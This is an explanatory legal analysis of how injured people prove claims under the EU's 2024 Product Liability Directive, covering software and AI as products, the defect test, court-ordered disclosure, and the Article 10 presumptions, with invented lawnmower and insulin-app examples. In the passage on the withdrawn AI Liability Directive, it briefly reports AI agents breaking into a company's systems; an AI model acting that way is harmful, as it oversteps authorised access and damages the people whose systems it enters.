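# Proving a claim under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive: disclosure, presumptions, defences and time limits

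## What an injured person must prove, and why the law was rewritten

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures people or damages their property. In the European Union, the main rules come from a directive, a law that each member state puts into effect through its own legislation (transposition). Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive) has governed the field for four decades. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) (the 2024 directive) replaces it. The 2024 directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. No court has yet applied it, so any account of its effect is an interpretation of the text. Its articles contain the binding rules, while its recitals, a numbered preamble, guide the interpretation of those rules but create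 no rights on their own.

### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to show that somebody was careless. Both directives drop that requirement and make a manufacturer liable for a defective product however careful it was, so the argument in court is about the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal for the new law, traces this change to the twentieth century, when claimants found fault very hard to prove as production grew more technical.

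Under Article 10(1) of the 2024 directive, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. Suppose a robotic lawnmower runs over its owner's foot. The owner must prove that the injury occurred, that the mower lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that this lack caused the injury. The owner does not have to prove that an engineer should have spotted the problem. National law determines how convinced the court must be, and often requires a high degree of probability.

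Only natural persons have this right, though an insurer that has taken over a person's claim can sue on it. Liability falls first on the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component. If that manufacturer is based outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the claimant can sue a fulfilment service provider, a firm that stores and dispatches goods. This will seldom help when the manufacturer is a foreign AI developer, because a purely online service doesn't require anyone to store or dispatch goods.

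### What the 1985 directive left unsolved

The Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old law counted 798 court cases between 2000 and 2016. Claimants won 476 of them, about 60%. Among the claims that failed, 53% did so because the claimant could not prove the defect (32%) or the causal link (21%). That is roughly 170 cases, or one in five of all those counted.

The count is almost certainly too low, as the European Commission acknowledged, because many lower courts do not publish their judgments and parties often settle confidentially. It also leaves out everyone who saw no way to prove a defect and never sued. The figures provide very little evidence about AI. Raw materials, medicines and vehicles made up 52% of the cases, and the evaluation found only one about harm from software. The Commission suggested that unclear rules may explain why there were so few software cases, but software may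 also have injured few people in those years.

Consumers and businesses disagreed about how serious the problem of proof was. In the Commission's public consultation, 135 of 139 consumer groups, NGOs and members of the public thought that technically complex products make liability hard to prove to a large extent, compared with 45 of 101 businesses. The industry federation Business Europe argued that national courts could already ease the burden when necessary, and some case law supported this. The EU's Court of Justice had let judges infer a causal link from sufficiently solid circumstantial evidence, and had accepted that a pacemaker could count as defective because another from the same production series was. Consumer organisations replied that such help did not go far enough and varied from country to country. The 1985 directive also gave claimants no right to technical information held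 by the manufacturer.

It was also unclear whether the 1985 directive, which covered "movables", applied to software. Austria and Belgium read it as covering only tangible things. The consumer organisation BEUC worried most about software that a buyer adds later, such as a new module for a domestic robot. If the robot then hurts someone, the hardware maker can argue that the defect arose after it sold the robot, and the software maker can argue that software is not a product. Software companies defended their position by saying that they cannot control how customers use their code, but the Commission replied that the maker of any component could say the same.

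Compensation for damage to data was similarly hard to obtain. In a Bulgarian case, a faulty hard drive erased the contents of the claimant's computer. The court accepted in principle that the loss was recoverable, but the claimant could not prove what had been on the computer. The 1985 directive also excluded property damage below €500. Some countries deducted that sum from every award as well, so a person with €800 of damage received €800 in one state and €300 in another. The 2024 directive has no such threshold.

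### Products and damage covered by the 2024 directive

Software now counts as a product, whether it is supplied on a device, over a network, from the cloud or by subscription. Under recital 13, a provider of an AI system, as defined in the EU's AI Act, is treated as a manufacturer. A digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and it is within the manufacturer's control.

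The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. It does apply if they charge for the software or collect personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

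Information is not a product either, which excludes e-books, media files and bare source code. Courts will have to decide whether this exclusion covers dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. The advice is text, but software produced it by running, and recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage through its execution.

Article 6 lists the types of damage that give a right to compensation, and recital 24 names several that do not.

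| Harm | Compensation under the 2024 directive |
|---|---|
| Death or personal injury | Yes, including medically recognised damage to psychological health |
| Damage to property | Yes, except for the defective product itself and for property in exclusively professional use |
| Destruction or corruption of data | Yes, but not for data in professional use, even if the owner also uses them privately |
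| Pain and suffering | Where it results from one of the harms above and national law compensates it |
| Pure economic loss, discrimination, breach of privacy | Not by themselves |

The limits on claims for property and data differ. For example, a translator might use one laptop for both work and home. If a defective program makes the battery catch fire, the translator can claim for the laptop and for lost family photographs, but not for lost translations. If a free backup of the photographs exists, the translator cannot claim for them either, because there is no material loss.

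The last row of the table matters most for AI. An applicant rejected for a job because of biased recruitment software, or a borrower refused a loan because of a faulty credit score, has no claim under the directive. They must rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law or national liability rules instead.

### The test of a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The expectation is that of the public at large, so one buyer's unusual expectations do not count. Poor performance alone does not make a product defective, so a translation app that produces clumsy sentences is defective only if it is also unsafe.

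To decide whether a product is defective, the court weighs all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other products connected to it, mandatory safety and cybersecurity requirements, and any recall. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a standing notice that an AI system makes mistakes should not defeat a claim by itself. Under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better version has been released, but the article does not stop it from considering that fact alongside other evidence.

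One circumstance on the list is the effect of any ability to go on learning or acquire new features after the product reaches the market. In the stronger wording of Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Under the article, however, the ability to learn is only one factor among several, and the claimant must still show that the product fell short of the expected safety, so manufacturers are not liable for everything a learning system does. The recital does weaken one argument they are likely to make, that nobody programmed the behaviour.

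Because the test concerns safety rather than mechanism, a claimant can in principle use what the product did to argue that it was defective. National courts had already begun to accept such arguments under the old law. In a case that the European Commission cites, English judges inferred that a bike was defective because its brakes seized without warning, while those on other bikes of the same type did not. This comparison is harder with AI. A driving system may cause fewer accidents than people do and still make an error that no attentive driver would make. The directive does not settle whether a court should compare such a system with a careful human, rival systems or its own average record.

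The date of the assessment matters too. Normally the court looks to the time when the product came onto the market. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the relevant moment is when that control ends. Article 4(5) gives two ways in which a manufacturer can have control:

- It integrates or supplies a component (a software update, for instance) or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to a third party's doing so.
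- It has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else.

The second is very broad, because it covers a manufacturer that is able to issue updates even if it never has. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers clearly has that ability for as long as the service lasts. Under the first, a manufacturer does not consent to an add-on merely by making the connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. But if it advertises a smart television as including a video app, it is liable for defects in that app even when the buyer has to download it from another company's website. Control also restricts the manufacturer's defence that a defect arose only after the product left its hands.

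### Dates and national laws

The directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it. The original text applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive was to continue for products marketed before that date. Neither would have covered a product marketed on 9 December. The European Union fixed this in a corrigendum of 7 May 2026, so the new directive now applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026.

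An AI system that reached the market in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules, at least at first. Recitals 39 and 40 treat a substantially modified product as a new one, whether the change comes from a software update or continuous learning. On that reading, a substantial modification after 8 December 2026 would bring an older system under the 2024 directive.

Transposition is running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Another twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, and Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) had listed the vote for the 8th. Austria still had no government bill in early December.

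Sweden's government sent parliament its bill, *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026), on 15 October. The responsible committee backed it on 19 November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), with a vote planned for 25 November. The proposed start date is 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the directive's deadline. Such delays matter to claimants because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect. Until then, courts must apply the older national law, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the new directive.

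Once the national laws exist, they should differ little, because Article 3 forbids rules stricter or laxer than the directive's unless the directive itself allows them, as it does for compensation for pain and suffering. This approach is called maximum harmonisation. Some drafts may breach Article 3. Denmark wants to keep its own fault-based liability for distributors, and Reed Smith expects argument over whether that is compatible with the directive.

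Two closing provisions should make the new law easier to study than the old one. Under Article 19, states must publish final judgments of their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. Under Article 20, the Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. The database will not include settlements, and under the old law parties resolved 46% of claims by direct negotiation. Few cases over products first sold in December 2026 are likely to have completed an appeal by 2030.

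### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The 2024 directive leaves national claims based on fault or contract intact. Fault-based claims are broader in some respects. Companies can bring them, users of a product can be defendants, and some national laws compensate pure economic loss or discrimination. However, the claimant must prove fault. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make that proof easier where AI was involved. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) says that national fault rules "are not adapted" to claims for harm from AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

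The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive "a big mistake" and asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted a new act to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, on the centre-right, answered that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. At a summit in Dublin that month, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026,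 *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

Both sides' arguments are incomplete. The AI Act sets duties meant to prevent harm and lets regulators fine companies that breach them, but a fine does not compensate the person harmed. The charger comparison describes a case that the 2024 directive already covers, since a person injured by a defective AI product on the market can sue its manufacturer without proving fault. A revived liability act would matter more to those the directive does not cover, such as a company whose systems an AI agent breaks into or a job applicant rejected by biased software.

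## How a court orders evidence to be disclosed

Unlike the 1985 directive, Article 9 of the 2024 directive gives claimants a right to see the manufacturer's records of how a product works. If a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence (disclosure), within limits that protect the defendant. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

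### A plausible claim

Article 9 applies only once the claimant has sued, and it does not change national rules on pre-trial disclosure. In a country with no such rules, the claimant must accept the cost and risk of a lawsuit before seeing whether the manufacturer's records support the claim.

The claimant must present facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The directive does not define plausibility, but showing it must be easier than proving the claim, or disclosure would come too late to help. Three German lawyers at Freshfields ask in *Product Risks Today* (2025) whether a logically coherent account is enough. The German government wants slightly more. According to the explanatory notes to its bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4297*), a claimant will normally meet the plausibility standard by setting out a coherent claim and pointing to concrete signs that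 make it somewhat probable.

The owner of the robotic lawnmower could probably do this with a medical report, the mower itself and a description of the accident. This is harder when the product is software on someone else's server. A person who fell ill after following a chatbot's advice on dosage may have nothing to show the court without a copy of the conversation.

### Evidence at the defendant's disposal

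The defendant must disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". This phrase seems to cover more than evidence in the defendant's physical possession, since a company can retrieve logs it stores with a cloud provider. It is less clear whether the phrase covers records that a supplier holds but must hand over to the manufacturer under their contract.

Evidence can take forms other than documents. Freshfields expects courts to order disclosure of technical information about a product, findings from monitoring it after sale, and information about similar products. Reed Smith warns companies that their correspondence with in-house lawyers may have to be disclosed too, because many member states do not treat it as privileged. That could include an email in which a company lawyer discusses a known fault.

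Under recital 42, the defendant may also have to create new documents "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". The EU's Court of Justice had already accepted this in *PACCAR* (2022), a case about a cartel of truck makers. A manufacturer might have to draw up a table of all reported collisions by software version, even if it had never made one.

This probably does not extend to a fresh test run, because a test produces new information, while compiling and classifying rearrange information that already exists. A claimant could answer that the recital only gives examples, and that a company with the model and the original input can repeat the event in seconds. That argument is reasonable for replaying one input but weak for a long series of experiments. A replay can also mislead, because many models give varying answers to the same input and the company may have changed the model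 since the accident. A court that refuses to order a test under Article 9 may still be able to appoint an expert to run one, depending on national procedure.

The same distinction applies to an explanation of a model's output. If the company's engineers have investigated the accident, their report is existing evidence. If they reached a conclusion but never wrote it down, the claimant can use *PACCAR* to argue for disclosure, since the Bundestag notes cite it for documents compiled from a defendant's "knowledge" as well as its data. If nobody knows why the model behaved as it did, there is nothing to compile, and Article 9 probably does not require the company to do new research to find out.

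### What to request about an AI system

The directive contains no list of AI evidence. The records most likely to help are these:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Inputs, outputs, software version and human interventions at the time | Why the model produced an output, or anything the system did not record |
| Test results | Known failure rates, and whether the company tested similar conditions | That a known failure caused this injury |
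| Version history | Whether behaviour changed after an update, and who supplied it | That the old version was defective merely because a better one followed |
| Incident reports | Whether the same thing happened to other people | That the product is safe, if there are few reports |
| Training-data records | Gaps, such as too few images of children | How a gap affected one particular output |
| Explanations given to the user | What the user could have checked | Whether the explanation matched the model's actual reasoning |

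Claimants will usually need to combine several of these kinds of evidence. If the mower's log shows that it detected an obstacle and kept moving, and incident reports describe the same behaviour elsewhere, that would be good evidence of a defect even if nobody has examined the model's internals. Training-data records are much less directly connected to the accident, and a court may find a request for all of them disproportionate.

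Explanations need particular care, as *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) shows by comparing two imaginary AI systems for medical diagnosis. The "Oracle" gives a doctor its conclusion without reasons, while the "AI Colleague" justifies its conclusion as another doctor would. The comparison uses a simple game-theoretic model with assumed costs and no observations of real doctors.

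In the model, a doctor who wrongly overrules the Oracle bears the whole liability, *L*, while one who follows it into an error bears a fraction *s* of it. If the Oracle is right with probability *p*, following it costs the doctor (1 − *p*)*sL* on average, and overruling it costs *pL*. Following it is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*). That threshold is one half if the doctor bears all the liability for a shared error and one third if the doctor bears half, so doctors have a reason to follow even a mediocre system.

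Explanations change this, because a doctor who can examine the reasoning can also be blamed for missing a mistake in it. With a perfect explanation, checking is the better strategy for any doctor whose diligence is more than half the maximum. For a system that is right 70% of the time and scores half the maximum for explainability, the threshold under the formula is about 81%.

An explanation obtained through disclosure may help an injured patient by revealing an error in the system, but the manufacturer can also use it to argue that the doctor should have noticed the error. Under Article 13 of the 2024 directive, that argument should not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient if a defect also contributed to the injury.

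Wei and colleagues also discuss explanations that do not match how the system reached its conclusion. Such an explanation can make a wrong diagnosis look sound, or a correct one look doubtful, and they suggest that the manufacturer could then be solely responsible. To prove the mismatch, a patient would need the manufacturer's own tests of the explanations' accuracy. If the manufacturer never ran any, the patient would again have to ask for a new experiment.

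### Proportionality and speculative requests

The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, considering the legitimate interests of both parties and of third parties. Under recital 42, courts should avoid "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information, but recital 43 leaves it to national law how specific a request must be. The required specificity matters a great deal for AI because outsiders rarely know which files a developer keeps. If claimants had to name each document, the right to disclosure would be of little use to them, but a request for everything about a model would be the kind of broad search manufacturers fear.

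A sensible compromise is to request a category of records over a limited period, such as all the mower's logs from the day of the accident. The AI Act makes such requests easier for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI in many medical devices. Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation for these systems must contain, including test reports, information about training data and changes to the system over its life, so a claimant can tell which records should exist and ask for them.

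In its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objects that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure. It also expects that companies will need to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests. The tests of plausibility, relevance and proportionality should stop most baseless requests, but they won't eliminate the cost of responding, since a company may have to search its records to show that a request is excessive.

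### Trade secrets

A trade secret does not automatically entitle the defendant to withhold evidence. The court considers secrecy when deciding what disclosure is proportionate, and can then control who sees the material. For example, it can restrict access to documents, limit the number of people at a hearing or provide only redacted versions (Recital 45). These measures can continue after the case ends, but the court must balance them against the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial.

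The German bill, for example, borrows the procedure of Germany's trade secrets law, which lets a court classify information as confidential if it may be a trade secret. According to the Bundestag notes, people who receive the information generally may not use or reveal it outside the case, and the court can penalise them if they do. The court can also restrict access to a small group, which must include at least one natural person from each party and that party's legal representatives.

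That minimum appears to rule out the *in camera* procedure that Freshfields raises as an option, in which the court sees the evidence but the other side does not. DIHK wants stronger procedural safeguards for secrets. Claimants have the opposite concern, because an injured person and their lawyer may be unable to interpret a model's test data. A fair trial will therefore often depend on whether the court also admits their technical expert to the group.

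### Presentation in understandable form

A court can order a party to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. This may be necessary for evidence about digital products, for example (Recital 42). A manufacturer should not be able to comply by delivering a million lines of raw logs without a key to their codes.

Freshfields understands the aim as sparing claimants the need for experts, and warns that this could be a heavy burden in technical industries. The aim looks too ambitious for AI cases. Even a clear summary depends on the defendant's choices about which tests to include and what counts as a failure, and those choices can change the impression it gives. Someone has to check the summary against the underlying data. Article 9 does not fund that check, so claimants will depend on national rules about legal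 aid, court-appointed experts and the recovery of costs. For someone claiming for lost family photographs, an expert may cost more than the claim is worth.

### The defendant's own request

Defendants can also request evidence under Article 9(2). They must present facts and evidence showing why they need it to counter the claim, and the same limits of necessity and proportionality apply. The mower's manufacturer might ask for the mower itself, the settings in the owner's app, and proof that the owner had installed a safety update. In a case of psychological harm from a chatbot, the request could cover private conversations and medical records. Recital 44 requires courts to protect confidential information here as well. The directive creates no presumption against a claimant who refuses to disclose evidence, so national law determines the consequences.

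### Records that no longer exist

Disclosure can't recover deleted evidence. Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable party, so a provider could lawfully delete the decisive log long before the case starts. A claim over a latent injury can be brought up to 25 years after the product reached the market, and by then the technical documentation may be gone too.

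These duties do not apply to AI systems outside the high-risk category, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028. Where they don't apply, the manufacturer's retention policy may determine which logs survive. An injured person can immediately ask the company in writing to preserve the logs, but Article 9 does not require it to do so before a lawsuit begins.

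### Evidence held by a model supplier

Many AI products run on a model from another company. The firm that sells a medical chatbot may have the chatbot's conversations and its own test results, but not the records of how its supplier trained the model. Under Recital 43, the directive does not cover disclosure by third parties, so Article 9 gives the claimant no right to the supplier's records unless the supplier is also a defendant.

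The claimant can also sue the supplier as the maker of a defective component. However, Wagner (2024) explains in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that a component maker, such as a software provider, is liable only for defects in its own part, including how that part interacts with the whole product. The claimant must therefore make it plausible that the model itself was defective, often before seeing any evidence that could show whether the fault lies in the model or in the chatbot built on it. Suing a foreign supplier's importer or authorised representative may be easier but less useful, because that company may hold few technical records.

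A similar gap appears if the claimant sues someone other than the manufacturer. Wei and colleagues point out that patients who find a defect too hard to prove may sue the doctor or hospital instead. The AI manufacturer is then a third party. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence even if they were not defendants, but only in fault-based claims.

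### Belgium, Germany and Ireland

National law can fill some of these gaps. Article 877 of Belgium's Judicial Code lets a court order a party or a third party to produce a document, but only if there are strong indications that they hold a document containing proof of a relevant fact. That rule is hard to use for someone who doesn't know what a developer has on file. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive's disclosure duty goes further.

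Germany also has a narrow general rule, which covers documents that a party has specifically referred to and can extend to third parties. According to the Bundestag notes, German law already allows broader disclosure for competition, copyright and patent claims. German courts therefore have some experience with it, despite DIHK's objection.

In Ireland, parties to civil cases have long had to disclose relevant documents to each other, a process called discovery. A party requests categories of documents and explains why it needs them, and the court can also order people outside the case to disclose documents. The directive's main additions there will probably be requirements to compile new documents and to present evidence clearly. Reed Smith reported that Ireland had not published a draft law by late summer. A delay in the disclosure rules would affect Irish claimants less than claimants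 in Belgium or Germany.

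## When a court presumes a defect or its causal role

Even with the manufacturer's records, a claimant may be unable to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. Article 10 therefore lists five situations in which a court must presume one or both of these facts unless the defendant disproves them. The claimant must always prove the damage itself.

An invented example shows how the five work. An AI app calculates mealtime insulin doses for people with diabetes. It recommends 9 units to a patient who needs 6. The patient injects the 9 units, faints from low blood sugar and breaks a wrist.

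| Situation | What the patient shows | What the court presumes | How the company can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to disclose | The company withheld relevant evidence that it had to disclose | Defect | Prove that the app was not defective |
| Breach of a safety requirement | The app broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Dispute the breach or the rule's purpose, or prove that the app was not defective |
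| Obvious malfunction | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | Dispute the malfunction, or prove that it did not come from a defect |
| Typical damage | The app was defective, and such a defect typically causes this damage | Causal link | Prove that something else caused the damage |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Defect, causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or disprove the presumed fact |

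### Forerunners under the 1985 directive

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice had already let national courts infer what claimants could not prove directly. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer had discovered that a component in some of its pacemakers could fail early. The court held that if a series of such devices has a potential defect, judges can treat every device in that series as defective without examining each one.

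This idea appears in recital 30 of the 2024 directive, not among the Article 10 presumptions. Under the recital, a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". That wording looks narrower than the judgment, which required only a potential defect. The idea suits software because copies of one version are normally identical. If a court has found version 3.2 of the insulin app defective, the next patient who used that version has a strong argument. The argument is weaker if the app adapts to each user, because the copies then differ.

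In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. The court let judges infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing and the absence of a family history. But it rejected national rules under which certain facts would always prove causation. Article 10 goes further by requiring courts to draw certain conclusions, which the defendant can rebut.

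*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2022) analysed hypothetical cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. It concluded that an AI system's opacity, unpredictability and continuous learning could make causation very hard to prove, and recommended easing the burden on victims. The study predates the directive's adoption, so it helps explain the purpose of Article 10 but does not test how well the article works.

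### Refusal to disclose

If the defendant does not disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. In its draft law of August 2026, Sweden's government proposed that the presumption apply when a defendant disobeys a court order. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), an analysis of chatbots and social media, interprets Article 10 the same way.

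In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) expect most defendants to comply, because refusing could lose them the case. However, a refusal leads only to a presumption of defect, so the patient must still prove that the recommended dose caused the faint. The withheld logs may be the best evidence of that. Recital 43 leaves any further sanctions to national law.

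Article 10 does not specify what happens if a company discloses only part of the evidence, for example its test results but not its complaint records. Presuming a defect because one trivial file is missing would be disproportionate, but if only a total refusal triggered the presumption, companies could avoid it by disclosing selectively. A sensible court would ask whether the missing evidence could have affected its view of the defect. Logs that the company lawfully deleted before the lawsuit probably do not count as withheld evidence, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal.

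To rebut the presumption, the company must prove that the app was safe, which may be hard without the records it refused to disclose. National procedural rules determine whether it can produce them later in the case.

### Breach of a safety requirement

The second presumption applies only if the requirement is mandatory and is meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. An insulin app must meet such requirements because, as medical software, it falls under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended purpose.

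The AI Act adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, but not all of them would help the patient:

- The duties on risk management, accuracy and robustness (Articles 9 and 15) protect directly against a wrong dose.
- The duty to use suitable training data (Article 10) matters if, for instance, the data left out children and the patient is a child.
- The duty to enable human oversight (Article 14) matters if the app gave nobody a meaningful way to check or override its recommendation.
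- The duty to equip a system with logging (Article 12) does not itself prevent a wrong dose, but recital 46 of the 2024 directive says that missing logging functions trigger the presumption.
- The duty to state the provider's name and address (Article 16) has nothing to do with overdoses, so a breach should not trigger the presumption.

The logging example stretches the wording of Article 10, since logs mainly help people investigate an injury afterwards. It also covers only products that lack the means to log. Recital 46 does not mention companies that build in logging but delete the records too soon.

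None of these AI Act duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 law in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, including medical devices. The later date matters more for product liability, because many Annex III systems cause harm that the 2024 directive does not compensate, such as discrimination. An injured patient will therefore not be able to base a presumption on these duties for almost 20 months after the new liability rules begin.

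The gap will last much longer for some products. If a company has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An insulin app launched in July 2028, for example, could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

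The European Parliament and Council also moved machinery, which would normally include a robotic lawnmower, largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Breaching these requirements could trigger the presumption too.

A patient who asks a general chatbot about insulin may have no such requirement to rely on. Whether medical device law applies, and with it the AI Act's high-risk category for medical devices, depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, and a general chatbot's provider may not intend it to calculate doses.

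The company can rebut the presumption by proving that the app was safe despite the breach, but this will sometimes be impossible. Article 7 already treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, so failing a mandatory accuracy requirement may itself be a defect. The presumption is more useful for a breach such as missing logs, where the company could still use test results to show that the app's doses were accurate.

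A recall does not create a presumption by itself (recital 34), though the court must consider it when assessing the defect. But a recall notice may help a claimant use Article 10. For example, if the company admits in its notice that a version of the app failed a mandatory accuracy test, the patient can rely on that admission to prove the breach.

### Obvious malfunction

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in foreseeable use (recital 46). The European Law Institute points out that this presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do. Recommending 60 units of insulin instead of 6 would probably qualify, but recommending 9 probably would not, because seeing that 9 is wrong takes medical knowledge and the patient's glucose readings. Many AI errors are also plausible enough that only an expert would notice them.

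A wrong output is not always a malfunction. The European Law Institute warns that some software errors are unavoidable and that the public is entitled to expect reasonable safety rather than perfection.

Sweden's bar association wanted to limit the presumption to malfunctions that the defendant does not dispute, because recital 46 describes a defect whose existence is "undisputed". The Swedish government refused, since any defendant could then escape the presumption by disputing the malfunction. It did accept that the word "obvious" sets a high standard for the claimant's evidence.

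The claimant must also prove that the malfunction caused the damage. Suppose the app recommended 60 units and the patient proves that this dose caused the faint. The company might reply that the patient entered 600 grams of carbohydrate instead of 60, so the app calculated correctly. That could show there was no malfunction, but the patient could argue that a safe app would have questioned such an unlikely entry. Typing errors are foreseeable, and Article 7 takes foreseeable use into account.

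### Damage typical of the defect

Once the claimant proves the defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. Too much insulin typically causes low blood sugar, so if the patient proves that the app overestimated doses, the company has to prove another cause, such as a skipped meal or a faulty insulin pen.

Under recital 47, courts should rely mainly on similar cases to decide what damage a defect typically causes. There may be no such cases for a new AI product, but the effects of excess insulin are well known, whether a doctor or an AI system recommended the dose. It will be harder to say what psychological harm a badly designed companion chatbot typically causes.

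Swedish insurers questioned whether this presumption can apply when the court has only presumed the defect. Article 10(3) requires that the defect "has been established". The Swedish government (Regeringen) saw nothing in that wording to prevent courts from combining the two presumptions, but noted that the Court of Justice will ultimately decide. If courts agree with the government, a patient could win by proving that the product breached an accuracy requirement and that the injury is typical of the defect.

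Combining the presumptions of defect and causation works less well after a refusal to disclose. The court may then presume a defect without knowing what it was, so it can't say which damage is typical of it. Claimants should therefore allege a specific defect from the start, such as an app overestimating evening doses, so that the court can presume that defect.

### Excessive difficulty

Schroeder and colleagues consider the fifth presumption perhaps the most consequential. It applies if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, but shows that what they have difficulty proving is likely. Under Article 10(4), such difficulties arise mainly from technical or scientific complexity, but they can have other causes.

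Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and treats a causal link as complex if proving it would mean explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty. In an AI case, the claimant also does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish.

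The patient could argue that a machine-learning model produced the dose and that the disclosed files do not show why it recommended 9 units. The company could answer that an expert can compare the app's recommendations with standard dosing formulas in an afternoon. If so, the difficulty may not be excessive, because the patient can prove the defect from the app's outputs without understanding the model.

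Regeringen reports a view from the Commission's meetings on transposition that a claimant can rely on Article 10(4) without first requesting disclosure, although the wording "despite the disclosure of evidence" might suggest otherwise. A claimant who never asked for obviously useful logs may still struggle to persuade a court that proof was excessively difficult.

A Swedish appeal court, Svea hovrätt, observed that this rule works differently from the other four. Under those, a claimant proves one fact, such as a breach of a safety requirement, and the court presumes another. Under this rule, the claimant must prove the fact to be presumed, but to a lower standard.

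### "Likely" in numbers

The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that it means more than 50% and that the national standard of proof is 90%. If the evidence suggests a 70% chance that the insulin app was defective, the patient would fail under the ordinary standard but succeed under Article 10(4).

The result is harder to justify when the patient relies on Article 10(4) for both facts. Suppose there is a 60% chance the app was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance the defect caused the faint. The chance that a defect caused the faint is then 36% (0.6 × 0.6). A court that considers each fact separately would find both likely and presume both. The company would have to pay even though there was a 64% chance that no defect in its app caused the injury.

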